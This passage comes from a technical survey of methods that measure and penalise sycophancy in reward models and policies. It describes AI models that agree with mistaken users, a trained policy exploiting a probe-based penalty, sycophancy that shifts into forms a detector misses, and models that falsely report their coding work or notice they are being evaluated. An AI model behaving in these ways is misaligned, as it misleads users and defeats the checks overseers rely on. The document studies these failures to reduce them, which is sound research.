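Including users who are wrong doesn't prevent errors caused by qualities that nobody has scored. In the earlier regression example, the weight on agreement included the whole 0.6 that belonged to warmth, because every agreeing response was warm. The same happens here. The log-odds become 1.8 when the user is right and −0.2 when she is wrong. Weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 1.0 for agreement fit both figures exactly, so the problem can't be detected from the data.

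Leaving warmth out distorts the estimate for agreement because the two are correlated. If warmth were assigned at random to one response in each pair, the estimate without it would be 0.37, close to the true 0.40. Randomising an attribute is therefore almost as good as measuring it, which helps because nobody can list everything people might like about a response.

Eldagla and colleagues found an extreme case in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for learning individual preferences. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks. The model could predict choices from the brackets, and it was right about 98% of the time. After the team corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%. Testing on new pairs had not exposed the problem because those pairs contained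 the same brackets.

Hidden influence can also come from the person judging. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and happen to like jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to predict that people in general prefer it. The same problem arises with sycophancy when users rate responses to their own prompts. The antibiotics user's belief affects both her question and her choice, so she may choose the agreeing response because she enjoys agreement or because she thinks the response is true.

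Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of confounding on a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They varied how often people judged by the standard that matched the prompt, such as harmlessness for a prompt meant to elicit something harmful. When the standard always matched the prompt, model design couldn't make up for the lack of mismatched examples, and all three of their reward models scored below 55% on mismatched cases. Accuracy rose once the training data included some mismatched cases, and a model with a separate head for each standard did better than one without. Adding an adversary that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt improved accuracy further.

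### Designs that separate the weights

In ordinary data, agreement is correlated with accuracy and warmth. Researchers can remove these correlations with a crossed design, which combines every version of one attribute with every version of the others. Here, the user is right, is wrong or has no view, and researchers write a warm and a curt version of both the accurate and the inaccurate response. Each cell gives the log-odds of choosing the accurate response, calculated with the weights from the example.

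| User | Equally warm responses | Only the accurate one is warm | Only the inaccurate one is warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| No view | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The data in which agreeing responses were always warm contained only two of these cells, 1.8 and −0.2, which is too few to determine three weights. Three well-chosen cells are enough, and the other six can then be used to test whether the weights are additive. For example, a single weight for warmth would be wrong if warmth raised the log-odds by 0.6 for users who are right and by 1.5 for users who are wrong.

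Counterfactual pairs measure a single weight more directly. If people compare a curt correction with the same correction plus a friendly opening, the log-odds of choosing the friendly version equal the weight on warmth. As with Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrites, the estimate includes anything else the rewriting adds, such as praise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for targeted experiments of this kind over passive data collection, but accept that controlling the qualities of text is difficult. Some combinations are naturally rare, such as a response both complete and very short.

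Crossed designs also need someone to label which users are right, and even a low error rate in those labels can distort the estimates. Suppose 5% of users are wrong, and a labeller catches all of them but also marks 1.3% of the users who are right as wrong. Then a fifth of the prompts labelled "wrong" come from users who are right. On those prompts, the true response agrees with the user, so people who choose it appear to be choosing a sycophantic response. In the example, the log-odds for the "wrong" group fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the estimated agreement weight rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Errors of this size are realistic, given how often Bhattacharjee and colleagues' language-model grader disagreed with human labellers.

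Another option is to ask people why they chose a response. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) notes that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and that any feature correlated with the choice can explain it. Its method, ReCouPLe, adds short reasons, such as preferring one sequence of actions because it picks up the large box, and trains the reward model to connect its representation of the behaviour with the stated reason. For sycophancy, this relies on people knowing and admitting that they liked being agreed with, but the participants studied by Cheng and colleagues don't seem to have known.

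Hand-assembled rewards also have this problem. Mohsin and colleagues combine five terms, and if two of them rose and fell together, the trained policy alone would not show which one had changed its behaviour.

### Testing a method with planted preferences

A method can fail to find something because it isn't there or because the method can't detect it. To help tell these apart, researchers can use planted controls, inserting a preference of known size into the data and checking whether the method recovers it. Eldagla and colleagues used planted controls to test Reward Basis Decomposition, the method they used to search for individual differences. This method divides a reward by person instead of by behaviour.

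The method represents a prompt and response as a vector $e(x,y)$ and gives person $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V\,(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in which responses can vary, $\bar{w}$ contains the weights everyone shares, and $\delta_u$ contains person $u$'s deviations from those weights. A single column has no fixed meaning because adjusting the weights can undo any invertible mixing of the columns. A researcher could make a column resemble agreement as much or as little as she liked without changing any prediction. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the products $V\bar{w}$ and $V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$, which don't change under such mixing.

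The choices alone don't fully determine the division between shared and personal parts either, because adding the same amount to $\bar{w}$ and subtracting it from every $\delta_u$ leaves all the rewards unchanged. The method settles the division by penalising large values of both parts, a reasonable convention that doesn't come from the data.

For the control, the team created 60 artificial people with known likes and dislikes and had them judge responses from a shared pool. Sharing the pool matters because a model could otherwise predict each person's choices by recognising which responses were written for her. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of new choices, while a person's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a person's own direction was 0.40 more accurate than another person's. On the real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about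 0.00.

The researchers then planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, using the real responses and the same small number of choices per person. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. This makes the null result on real data more informative, at least about strong preferences. But accurate prediction didn't guarantee correct identification, and in tests that compared each artificial person's recovered direction with the planted ones, the method matched about half of them to somebody else's.

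The team's attempts to name the shared direction show how hard direct labels can be to obtain. Its library of 11 named qualities contained the equivalent of only about 3.5 distinct directions. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so no one could tell which of the two a reward favours, however much data they had. As noted earlier, directions also depend on which language model writes the examples. When the researchers rescored the shared direction with the other model's examples, its alignment with diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance.

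Nobody seems to have run an equivalent control for agreement, but it would be simple. Researchers could take real pairs of responses, simulate choices between them with an agreement weight of 0.4, and see whether a method recovers 0.4. They could then repeat the test with an agreement weight of zero and a positive weight on warmth. A method that still reported a reward for agreement would be counting some other feature as agreement. These tests would check the statistical method, but not whether the agreement detector measures what people mean by agreement.

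### Whether the weight is a bias or a wish

Even a perfect experiment that put the agreement weight at 0.4 would not show whether a good reward should include it. People may want some agreement for its own sake, or agreement may distort their judgement in a way they would reject if they noticed it. They might even want more agreement but choose less of it because they think they ought to prefer correction.

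| Reading | What people want | What their choices add |
|---|---|---|
| A real wish | $0.8a + 0.4g$ | Nothing |
| A bias | $0.8a$ | $+0.4g$ |
| A suppressed wish | $0.8a + 1.0g$ | $-0.6g$ |

All three rows predict the same choices in every comparison, including every cell of a crossed design. These choices therefore can't show whether the agreement term reflects a bias or a wish for agreement, and it should be removed only if it is a bias.

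Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the general problem. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward there is a planner that connects them, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. There is also a mirror image. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

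$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a person who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one who is perfectly incompetent at pursuing the reverse.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work, because flipping both signs takes only a short instruction, so the mirror image is about as simple as the original. Explanations such as the planner that ignores its reward are probably simpler than any realistic account of human biases. Their argument assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. They conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, citing the long failure to find a simple one.

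In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that he has the better cards. The two goals are exact opposites, but both explain the call. Similarly, a rater who prefers the response endorsing antibiotics for a cold may want the truth and believe that response is true. We could learn more about Alice by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we would be interpreting her behaviour using many assumptions we already hold about people.

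The Bradley-Terry model assumes that random variation in people's choices is error and that every consistent tendency is part of what they want. By default, then, a reward model trained with it treats the agreement weight as part of what people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, and developers could state some of these openly. For example, developers could assume that a person who asks a factual question wants the true answer. The agreement weight would then count as a bias whenever a user is mistaken about a fact. Few people would object to this in the antibiotics case, where the false belief leads to a useless treatment. The assumption helps much less with the user's quarrel with her pharmacist, since she may have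 wanted comfort.

A developer could also decide that an assistant should not endorse false claims, whether or not users want it to. She then doesn't have to infer what people want, but she has to defend the rule as her own judgement rather than as something learned from users. The rule is easier to defend for factual claims than for softened feedback or reassurance, which the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues did not agree were sycophantic.

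Asking people to judge again after reflection gives them more say. If a rater stops preferring the agreeing response after reading how antibiotics work, that is a good reason to treat her first choice as a mistake. However, Armstrong and Mindermann describe proposals of this kind, including the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, as underdefined and disputed. They also cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Someone has to decide what raters read and how long they think, and assume that the later judgement counts for more. That assumption seems safe for colds and antibiotics. But the user who shouted at her pharmacist might know everything relevant, think about it for a week, and still prefer the response that takes her side.

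## Subtracting a sycophancy term from the reward

A developer who has decided that an assistant should not endorse false claims can keep the learned reward as it is, score agreement separately, and subtract that score:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is the output of an agreement detector, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the size of the penalty. Subtracting this penalty is the simplest form of reward decomposition in use. It needs no new comparisons and no retraining of the reward model. The developer also doesn't need to know how much weight the reward already gives to agreement, because she can raise $\lambda$ until the policy's behaviour has changed as much as she wants. However, the method depends heavily on the detector, since the policy will learn to avoid whatever the detector scores highly, sycophantic or not.

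### A probe inside the reward model

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran labelled examples through the reward model and trained a linear probe, a one-layer classifier, to use the model's internal activations to tell sycophantic responses from others. For multiple-choice answers, the probe's input was the activations at the answer letter. For longer responses, it was the average of the activations over all the response's tokens.

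The probe needed only 398 examples, from four sources:

| Examples | Number | What counted as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions about language-processing research | 100 | Agreeing with the user |
| Whether a film review is positive or negative | 100 | Agreeing with the user when she is wrong |
| Questions written to invite sycophancy | 106 | A pleasing answer written by GPT-4 |
| Feedback on poems | 92 | Praise if the user likes the poem, criticism if she dislikes it |

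A probe trained only on the opinions learned to give any agreement a positive score. The film reviews were meant to correct this, because they include users who are right.

The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly when it used activations from the sixteenth layer. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on a set of political questions not included in the training data. The second result slightly overstates how well the probe works on new questions, because the researchers chose the layer partly for the probe's performance on that set.

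Papadatos and Freedman also looked at the scores of individual words in a reply to someone who asked whether to stick to her values or adapt them to avoid conflict. Words such as "authenticity" and "integrity" scored lowest, meaning least sycophantic. The researchers take this as evidence that the probe measures sycophancy, but it could equally mean that the probe responds to vocabulary. In that case, a reply that flattered a user for her integrity might escape the penalty.

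To set $\lambda$, the researchers generated 32 responses to each of a set of poems and measured how much the reward and the probe's score varied across the responses. They chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty's standard deviation was three-quarters of the reward's. If the two were uncorrelated, the penalty would account for about 36% of the variance in the combined score. This puts the two scores on a common scale, but does not take into account how strongly the reward favours agreement.

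The test used feedback on poems. The language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each poem three times, once with no opinion from the user, once after she said she really liked it, and once after she said she really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comment after each opinion was more positive than the comment without one. The positivity gap is the percentage of poems that got a more positive comment when the user liked them, minus the percentage that did when she disliked them. The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion and 100 points for one that only echoed it. Starling-LM, a version of OpenChat-3.5 trained further with reinforcement learning, had a gap of 63 points, because its comments were more positive for 70% of poems when the user liked them and 7% when she disliked them.

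Papadatos and Freedman then applied best-of-$N$ selection with up to 32 drafts. They tested UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, on 300 poems. The gap grew with $N$ under the original reward and shrank under the penalised one. They also tested Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, on 100 poems. There, the original reward already reduced the gap, and the penalty reduced it further.

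The Starling results also show that the effect of selecting drafts with a reward model is a poor guide to the effect of training against it. Choosing among OpenChat-3.5's drafts with Starling-RM made the comments less sycophantic. But Starling-LM, which was trained against the same reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5.

Two further gaps limit the conclusions. First, the poem feedback data labelled neutral comments as non-sycophantic whatever the quality of the poem, so a policy could close the positivity gap by making bland comments on every poem. The experiments did not measure the quality of the selected comments, and the researchers left the trade-off between control and performance to later work. Second, best-of-N selection only chooses among drafts sampled from the existing model, whereas training can shift the policy towards responses that were once very rare,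 including sycophantic ones that the probe misses.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues derive the size of the penalty from a requirement on the trained policy. When the user's stance is false, training must not make the policy agree more often than the reference policy did:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A(x,y)]$$

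Many policies satisfy this requirement, including one that refuses to answer. The researchers pick whichever of them has the smallest KL divergence from $\pi^{*}_{\beta}$, the policy that training would have produced without the requirement.

Suppose again that every response either agrees or corrects. The requirement limits only how often a policy agrees, so the closest permitted policy to $\pi^{*}_{\beta}$ lowers the total probability of agreement just enough to meet it. This policy keeps the same relative probabilities among the agreeing responses and among the correcting ones.

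Subtracting the same amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing response has exactly this effect, because it multiplies each of their factors $e^{\beta r}$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. With $m_1$ and $m_0$ as the average factors of agreeing and correcting responses, the rate returns to its starting value when $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the penalty:

$$\lambda^{*}(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

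The maximum with zero means that the method leaves the reward alone wherever training would have reduced agreement anyway.

In the antibiotics example, where agreeing responses earn 1.0 and correcting ones 0.5, the penalty is exactly 0.5 at every optimisation strength. Both kinds of response then earn 0.5, and the policy agrees 40% of the time, as it did before training.

When rewards vary within each group, the penalty depends on $\beta$ and is close to the reward gap when optimisation is weak. In the earlier example, correcting responses always earn 1.0, while one agreeing response in ten earns 5 and the rest earn 0. The reward gap is −0.5, so a developer who used average rewards would apply no penalty. But the formula gives a penalty of about 1.8 at $\beta = 1$ and 3.4 at $\beta = 4$, because it weights the rare high-scoring response more heavily than an average does.

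The correction moves the policy as little as possible from what ordinary training would have produced, but it does not make the policy honest. If the reference policy agreed with mistaken users 40% of the time, the corrected policy does too, and its agreeing responses are still weighted towards those the reward model scores highest.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts on which the user is wrong. This penalty keeps agreement at the reference policy's rate only on average. Suppose there are two such prompts, and the reference policy agrees with the user 40% of the time on each. Agreeing responses earn 1.0 more reward than correcting ones on the first prompt, and both kinds earn equal reward on the second. At $\beta = 1$,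 the shared penalty is about 0.53, and agreement rises to 52% on the first prompt and falls to 28% on the second. If the first prompt is about doses of medicine and the second about film trivia, the increase on the first is a serious failure that doesn't show up in the average.

The formula is exact for KL-penalised training but does not apply to best-of-N selection. With four drafts and the constant rewards from the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.49 leaves agreement at 87% because agreeing responses still rank first. A penalty of 0.51 cuts agreement to under 3% because the user then sees an agreeing response only if all four drafts agree.

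Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. They cite the probe experiments as empirical validation of the shared penalty, but these experiments used best-of-N selection, penalised every response according to a continuous score, and set $\lambda$ without reference to the rate of agreement. The experiments support the general idea of subtracting an agreement score. Whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one remains untested, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge.

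### When the user is right

The minimal correction applies only to prompts where the user's stance is false, so the developer needs labels identifying those prompts. If she has no labels and subtracts the penalty on every prompt, she also penalises agreement with users who are right.

How much damage the penalty does depends on the reward. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.3 and agreement 0.8 on every prompt. Agreeing with a mistaken user then earns 0.5 more than correcting them, as in the example. When the user is right, agreement earns 1.1 more than contradiction. The penalty lowers this to 0.6, which removes only part of the excess over the 0.3 that accuracy alone would earn.

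Real rewards are less uniform. Suppose another user correctly writes that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. The reference policy agrees with him 80% of the time, but the reward model scores agreeing responses only 0.2 higher than contradicting ones, perhaps because it does not reliably distinguish true medical claims from false ones. Ordinary training at $\beta = 4$ would raise agreement to 90%. With the penalty of 0.5, contradicting him scores 0.3 higher than agreeing, and agreement falls to 55%, so the policy wrongly contradicts him 45% of the time.

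A fact-checker could prevent this by restricting the penalty to agreement with false stances. But if every response either agrees with the user's false stance or corrects it, subtracting 0.5 from the agreeing responses has the same effect on the policy as adding 0.5 to the correct ones, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the policy. A developer with a reliable fact-checker is therefore in effect rewarding accuracy. The agreement score adds something to an accuracy reward mainly when there is no reference answer, as with the poems or the user's quarrel with her pharmacist, and in those cases it is hard to say which agreement to penalize.

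### What the detector misses

Shapira and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is keeping the detector reliable under optimisation. A detector may be unable to tell a neutral response from one that endorses the user's stance only through its choice of facts.

Suppose the detector in the antibiotics example misses a fifth of agreeing responses, always of the same kind, such as those that explain how to take the leftover tablets without ever saying "you're right". The agreeing responses it detects lose 0.5 and earn the same reward as corrections, but the ones it misses keep their reward of 1.0.

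| Optimisation | True agreement | Agreement the detector reports | Undetected share of agreeing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| $\beta = 4$ | 60% | 21% | 65% |

At $\beta = 4$, the penalty keeps agreement well below the 83% that training would otherwise produce. But the detector misses most of the agreement that remains, so a developer who relied on it would think that sycophancy had fallen by a third when it had risen by half. Increasing the penalty doesn't solve this, because the policy would still agree about 50% of the time even if the penalty eliminated every response the detector recognises.

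Random errors do less harm than a consistent blind spot. If the detector missed a fifth of agreeing responses at random, each kind of agreeing response would lose 0.4 on average, and agreement at $\beta = 4$ would be 50% instead of 60%. The developer could correct for this by raising the penalty to 0.625. A higher penalty wouldn't fix a consistent blind spot, because the responses in it never incur the penalty.

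False alarms also change the policy. Suppose the detector also mistakes friendly corrections for agreement, and one correction in ten is friendly before training. After training at $\beta = 4$ with the same penalty, only about one in 70 would be friendly. The antibiotics user would still get good advice, but it would rarely be friendly.

### A judge's score as the penalty

A judge model can rate sycophancy from the text alone, without the access to a network's activations that a probe needs. It scores how far each response defers to the user, and the developer subtracts that score from the reward. A Stanford student's course project examined what happens inside the policy when it is trained this way. The project had a single author and was not peer reviewed, but unlike the probe experiments, it involved training the policy.

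The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO for 200 steps. Each prompt was a science question with two possible answers, and the user always said she was pretty sure of the wrong one. In one condition, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In another, the student subtracted a deference score from this reward. GPT-4.1-mini provided the score, which was scaled between 0 and 1.

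The student computed a direction in the model's activations by contrasting responses written under an instruction to please the user with responses written under an instruction to be honest. Adding this direction to the activations raised the judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100. The student then used the projection of a response onto this direction as a second measure of sycophancy. The table gives the changes from the untrained model on 200 new questions.

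| Reward | Correct answers, percentage points | Judge's score, out of 100 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 | −3.0 | −0.06 |
| Minus judge's score, first run | +5.0 | −4.4 | +0.29 |
| Minus judge's score, second run | +8.0 | −7.5 | +0.22 |
| Minus judge's score and projection | +0.5 | −1.7 | −2.76 |

With the judge-based penalty, the judge's scores showed less deference while the projection rose. The evidence doesn't support the interpretation that the sycophancy had become hidden. The rise is only about a tenth of the projection's standard deviation across responses, and the penalised policies gave more correct answers than the unpenalised one, which is hard to reconcile with hidden deference. When the student had the original model process the new responses, the projection rose by about the same amount. The change was therefore in the text, and the two measures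 gave conflicting results for it. Responses that politely restate the user's view before rejecting it might well produce this conflict.

The last row, where the projection was part of the reward, is more directly relevant to probe penalties. The projection fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's score did not change significantly and the answers hardly improved. The student concluded that the policy had learned to exploit the probe. This result illustrates the risk that Papadatos and Freedman's best-of-N experiments could not test, but it doesn't refute their method, because the condition had only one run and the probe came from the policy's own activations instead of a reward model's.

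The design also has a flaw that the table does not show. A policy could get a perfect correctness score by always choosing the answer the user had not suggested, because the user was always wrong and there were only two options. Accuracy on ordinary trivia questions did not change, but those questions contained no user opinion to contradict. The experiment should also have included users who were right.

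### Sycophancy scores in OpenAI's training

OpenAI has said that it trains against a measure of sycophancy. After its GPT-4o update of 2025 proved sycophantic, the company first withdrew it and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that such instructions are easy to change but have less effect than further training. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored how sycophantic responses were in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal.

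| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

The score for gpt-5-main, the version that answers most questions, is 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In a random sample of responses from early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI describes these figures as preliminary, but they are the best evidence that a developer can substantially reduce measured sycophancy in a widely used product.

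The reported results can't show how much the reward signal contributed, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI does not explain how it combined the score with other rewards, so we don't know whether it simply subtracted the score. It also doesn't report results separately for users who were right and users who were wrong. If the same scorer was used in training and testing, some of the improvement could be like that in the detector example, where reported agreement falls because the policy has shifted to forms of agreement the detector misses. Human ratings of the same conversations would help show whether this happened.

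OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is harder to connect to a sycophancy penalty. It says that improvements in alignment included changes to grading during reinforcement learning, and that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Its tests of deception towards users cover false reports about coding work and failures to admit that a search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the coding test four times as often as Astra and the search test ten times as often. Both tests measure dishonesty, but a model that reports its own work truthfully can still be sycophantic, for example by telling a user that her antibiotics will cure a cold.

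The same card reports that in simulated coding tasks based on OpenAI's internal traffic, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Measurements from real use are valuable because, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a low sycophancy score on fixed conversations may not reflect how it behaves with users.

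## Rewarding resistance to pressure and use of evidence separately

A penalty on agreement can't distinguish pressure, such as the antibiotics user's claim to be a nurse, from evidence, such as her positive throat swab. Mohsin and colleagues designed a GRPO reward to teach a policy to hold its answer under pressure and change it when the evidence changes. They present it as the first use of reward decomposition to reduce sycophancy, although Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty had already split the reward in a simpler way.

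### Opposed evidence and three levels of authority

Mohsin and colleagues distinguish two failures that a single score can hide. In pressure capitulation, a model abandons a correct answer because of social pressure. In evidence blindness, it ignores the evidence in the prompt. Avoiding the first requires pressure independence, which means taking the same position on the same evidence whether or not the user pushes. Avoiding the second requires evidence responsiveness, which means changing position when the evidence is reversed. A model that opposed universal basic income regardless of the evidence would be independent of pressure but unresponsive to evidence.

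The training data consist of 800 groups of prompts, some on factual questions and some on matters of opinion. For each group, a language model wrote a question, two opposing positions and a short passage of evidence for each position. In one group, the question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The passage in favour cites a Finnish pilot in which recipients reported better wellbeing and stayed in work at the same rate as a control group. The passage against cites a fall in labour supply of 10 to 15% and a cost of $3 trillion a year.

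The reference policy then answered the question twice, once with each passage, with no user opinion in the prompt. These answers served as the baselines. The researchers kept a group only if a classifier gave a probability of at least 0.40 that its baselines contradicted each other, and discarded it after five failed attempts. The basic-income baselines scored 0.981, and the average across accepted groups was 0.957. This check does not establish that the evidence in the passages is accurate.

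Finally, a user says that basic income would reduce poverty and provide security. She speaks as a student, as an economist who has studied welfare policy for years, or as a Nobel laureate who is absolutely certain. Three levels of authority and two passages make six prompts. The user always favours basic income, so the evidence supports her in half of the prompts. A model that learned to contradict every user would fail on that half. The Stanford course project lacked this safeguard because its users were always wrong.

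Before training, the model endorsed basic income in all three prompts where the evidence supported it. Where the evidence was against it, the model still endorsed it when answering the student, after an irrelevant sentence about gift cards for travellers. It told the economist that both positions had merit, and it told the laureate that she was absolutely right.

### Five terms from three measurements

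The reward relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. An NLI classifier gives a probability for each of these three relations. For example, "The pilot did not reduce employment" contradicts "The pilot put people out of work", but neither entails nor contradicts "The pilot was expensive". The order matters because a detailed report can entail a short summary without the summary entailing the report.

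Let $b$ be the baseline for the passage in the prompt, $y$ the policy's response and $o$ the user's opinion. Write $E(b,y)$ for the probability that the baseline entails the response and $K(b,y)$ for the probability that the baseline contradicts it. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the response contains hedging language and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Formula | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | $R_p = 1 - K(b,y)$ | All prompts |
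| Context fidelity | $R_c = E(b,y)$ | All prompts |
| Position consistency | $R_{pos} = E(b,y) - K(b,y)$ | Evidence against the user |
| Factual correctness | $R_q = E(b,y)$ | Factual questions |
| Agreement | $R_g = h(y) + E(o,y)$ | All prompts, subtracted |

The total is a weighted sum, with a multiplier $\lambda(y)$ that sets the reward to zero for any response under 60 words:

$$R = \lambda(y)\,\big(w_p R_p + w_c R_c + w_{pos} R_{pos} + w_q R_q - w_g R_g\big)$$

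The formulas for correctness and context fidelity are identical. Position consistency adds no new measurement either, because $R_{pos} = R_c + R_p - 1$. On a factual question where the evidence opposes the user, the expression in brackets therefore simplifies to

$$(w_c + w_q + w_{pos})\,E(b,y) \;-\; (w_p + w_{pos})\,K(b,y) \;-\; w_g R_g \;+\; w_p$$

The five terms use only three measurements: how well the response matches the baseline, how far it contradicts the baseline, and how much it hedges or endorses the user's opinion. Developers could get the same reward from three terms by setting the weights separately for each type of prompt.

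"Factual correctness" is also a misleading name for this reward term. The two passages on a factual question lead to contradictory answers, so at least one answer is wrong, but the term rewards whichever answer matches the passage in the prompt. If a passage claimed that antibiotics shorten colds, the term would reward the policy for saying so. That may be reasonable in a system that has to work from supplied documents, but it trains the policy to defer to the evidence in the prompt rather than to be accurate.

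The agreement term causes a different problem, because it applies even when the evidence supports the user. The table illustrates this for the basic-income question, using invented scores and setting every weight to 1. It omits the correctness term because the question is a matter of opinion.

| Evidence | Response | $R_p$ | $R_c$ | $R_{pos}$ | $R_g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For basic income | Endorses it and cites the pilot | 1.0 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 1.0 |
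| For basic income | Reports the pilot and draws no conclusion | 1.0 | 0.9 | – | 0 | 1.9 |
| Against basic income | Rejects it and cites the cost | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Against basic income | Tells the laureate she is right | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.9 | −1.9 |

The reward clearly favours the right response when the evidence opposes the user, but when the evidence supports her, a response that avoids the conclusion scores higher than one that states it. A smaller weight on agreement would shrink this advantage but not reverse it, because the two responses differ only in that term. The researchers' labels reflect the same confusion. They give only partial credit to a response that agreed with the economist and cited the Finnish pilot, although the evidence it was given supported her.

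### The warm-up and the length collapse

The policy first learns to imitate the pressure-free baselines in a supervised warm-up. GRPO then trains it on the pressured prompts with the five-term reward.

The first attempt at the GRPO stage failed. The average reward rose at first, but responses shrank to fewer than 60 tokens before the end of the first pass through the data, and the KL divergence from the reference policy reached 0.74. Mohsin and colleagues explain that very short responses all earned similar low rewards, so GRPO had no differences within a group to learn from. This could explain why the policy stopped improving, but not why its responses got shorter, because GRPO makes a response more probable only if it scores above the rest of its group. The NLI score may have rewarded the policy for leaving out details, since a two-sentence baseline can easily entail "Basic income is too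 expensive" but can't entail a long response full of details that the baseline never mentions.

The 60-word minimum stopped the collapse. Contrary to what the researchers suggest, it doesn't guarantee differences in reward within a group, because if every response is too short, they all get zero. It also conflicts with the warm-up. The two basic-income baselines printed in the paper have about 44 words each, so the policy first learns to write answers too short to get any reward in the next stage. A long sycophantic response can also have a negative total, as in the last row of the table, so the policy could get a higher reward by writing fewer than 60 words.

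With the minimum in place, training stayed stable and changed the policy very little, with an average KL divergence of 0.004 for Llama-3.1 and 0.003 for DeepSeek-R1. The policy differed from the base model mostly in the first token of the response, and the difference grew with the level of pressure. This suggests that training mainly changed how the policy begins its reply to an authoritative user.

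### Small gains in keeping a stance

The paper's clearest measure is stance consistency, the share of pressured responses that keep the position the model takes without pressure. Mohsin and colleagues measured it on 119 held-out groups, or 714 pressured responses per model.

| Model | Factual, before → after | Opinion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.981 → 0.988 | 0.947 → 0.969 |
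| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.986 → 0.990 | 0.960 → 0.975 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.963 → 0.976 | 0.937 → 0.961 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.951 → 0.968 | 0.919 → 0.951 |
| Qwen3 | 0.984 → 0.985 | 0.965 → 0.978 |
| Llama-3 | 0.888 → 0.929 | 0.935 → 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.971 → 0.969 | 0.932 → 0.969 |
| Average | 0.961 → 0.972 | 0.942 → 0.966 |

On average, the share of responses that changed position fell from 3.9% to 2.8% on factual questions and from 5.8% to 3.4% on opinions. The opinion results are fairly convincing because all seven models improved. On factual questions, Qwen3 barely changed and Llama-3.1 got slightly worse, by one or two responses at most. Most models were already so consistent that training had little to correct.

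The Llama-3.1 figures don't agree with each other. In the breakdown of its factual results by level of authority, consistency rises from 0.981 to 0.987 for the student, from 0.969 to 0.979 for the expert and from 0.953 to 0.971 for the laureate. These average 0.968 before training and 0.979 after, but the overall figure falls from 0.971 to 0.969. With equal numbers of prompts at each level, the overall figure can't fall if all three levels rise, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

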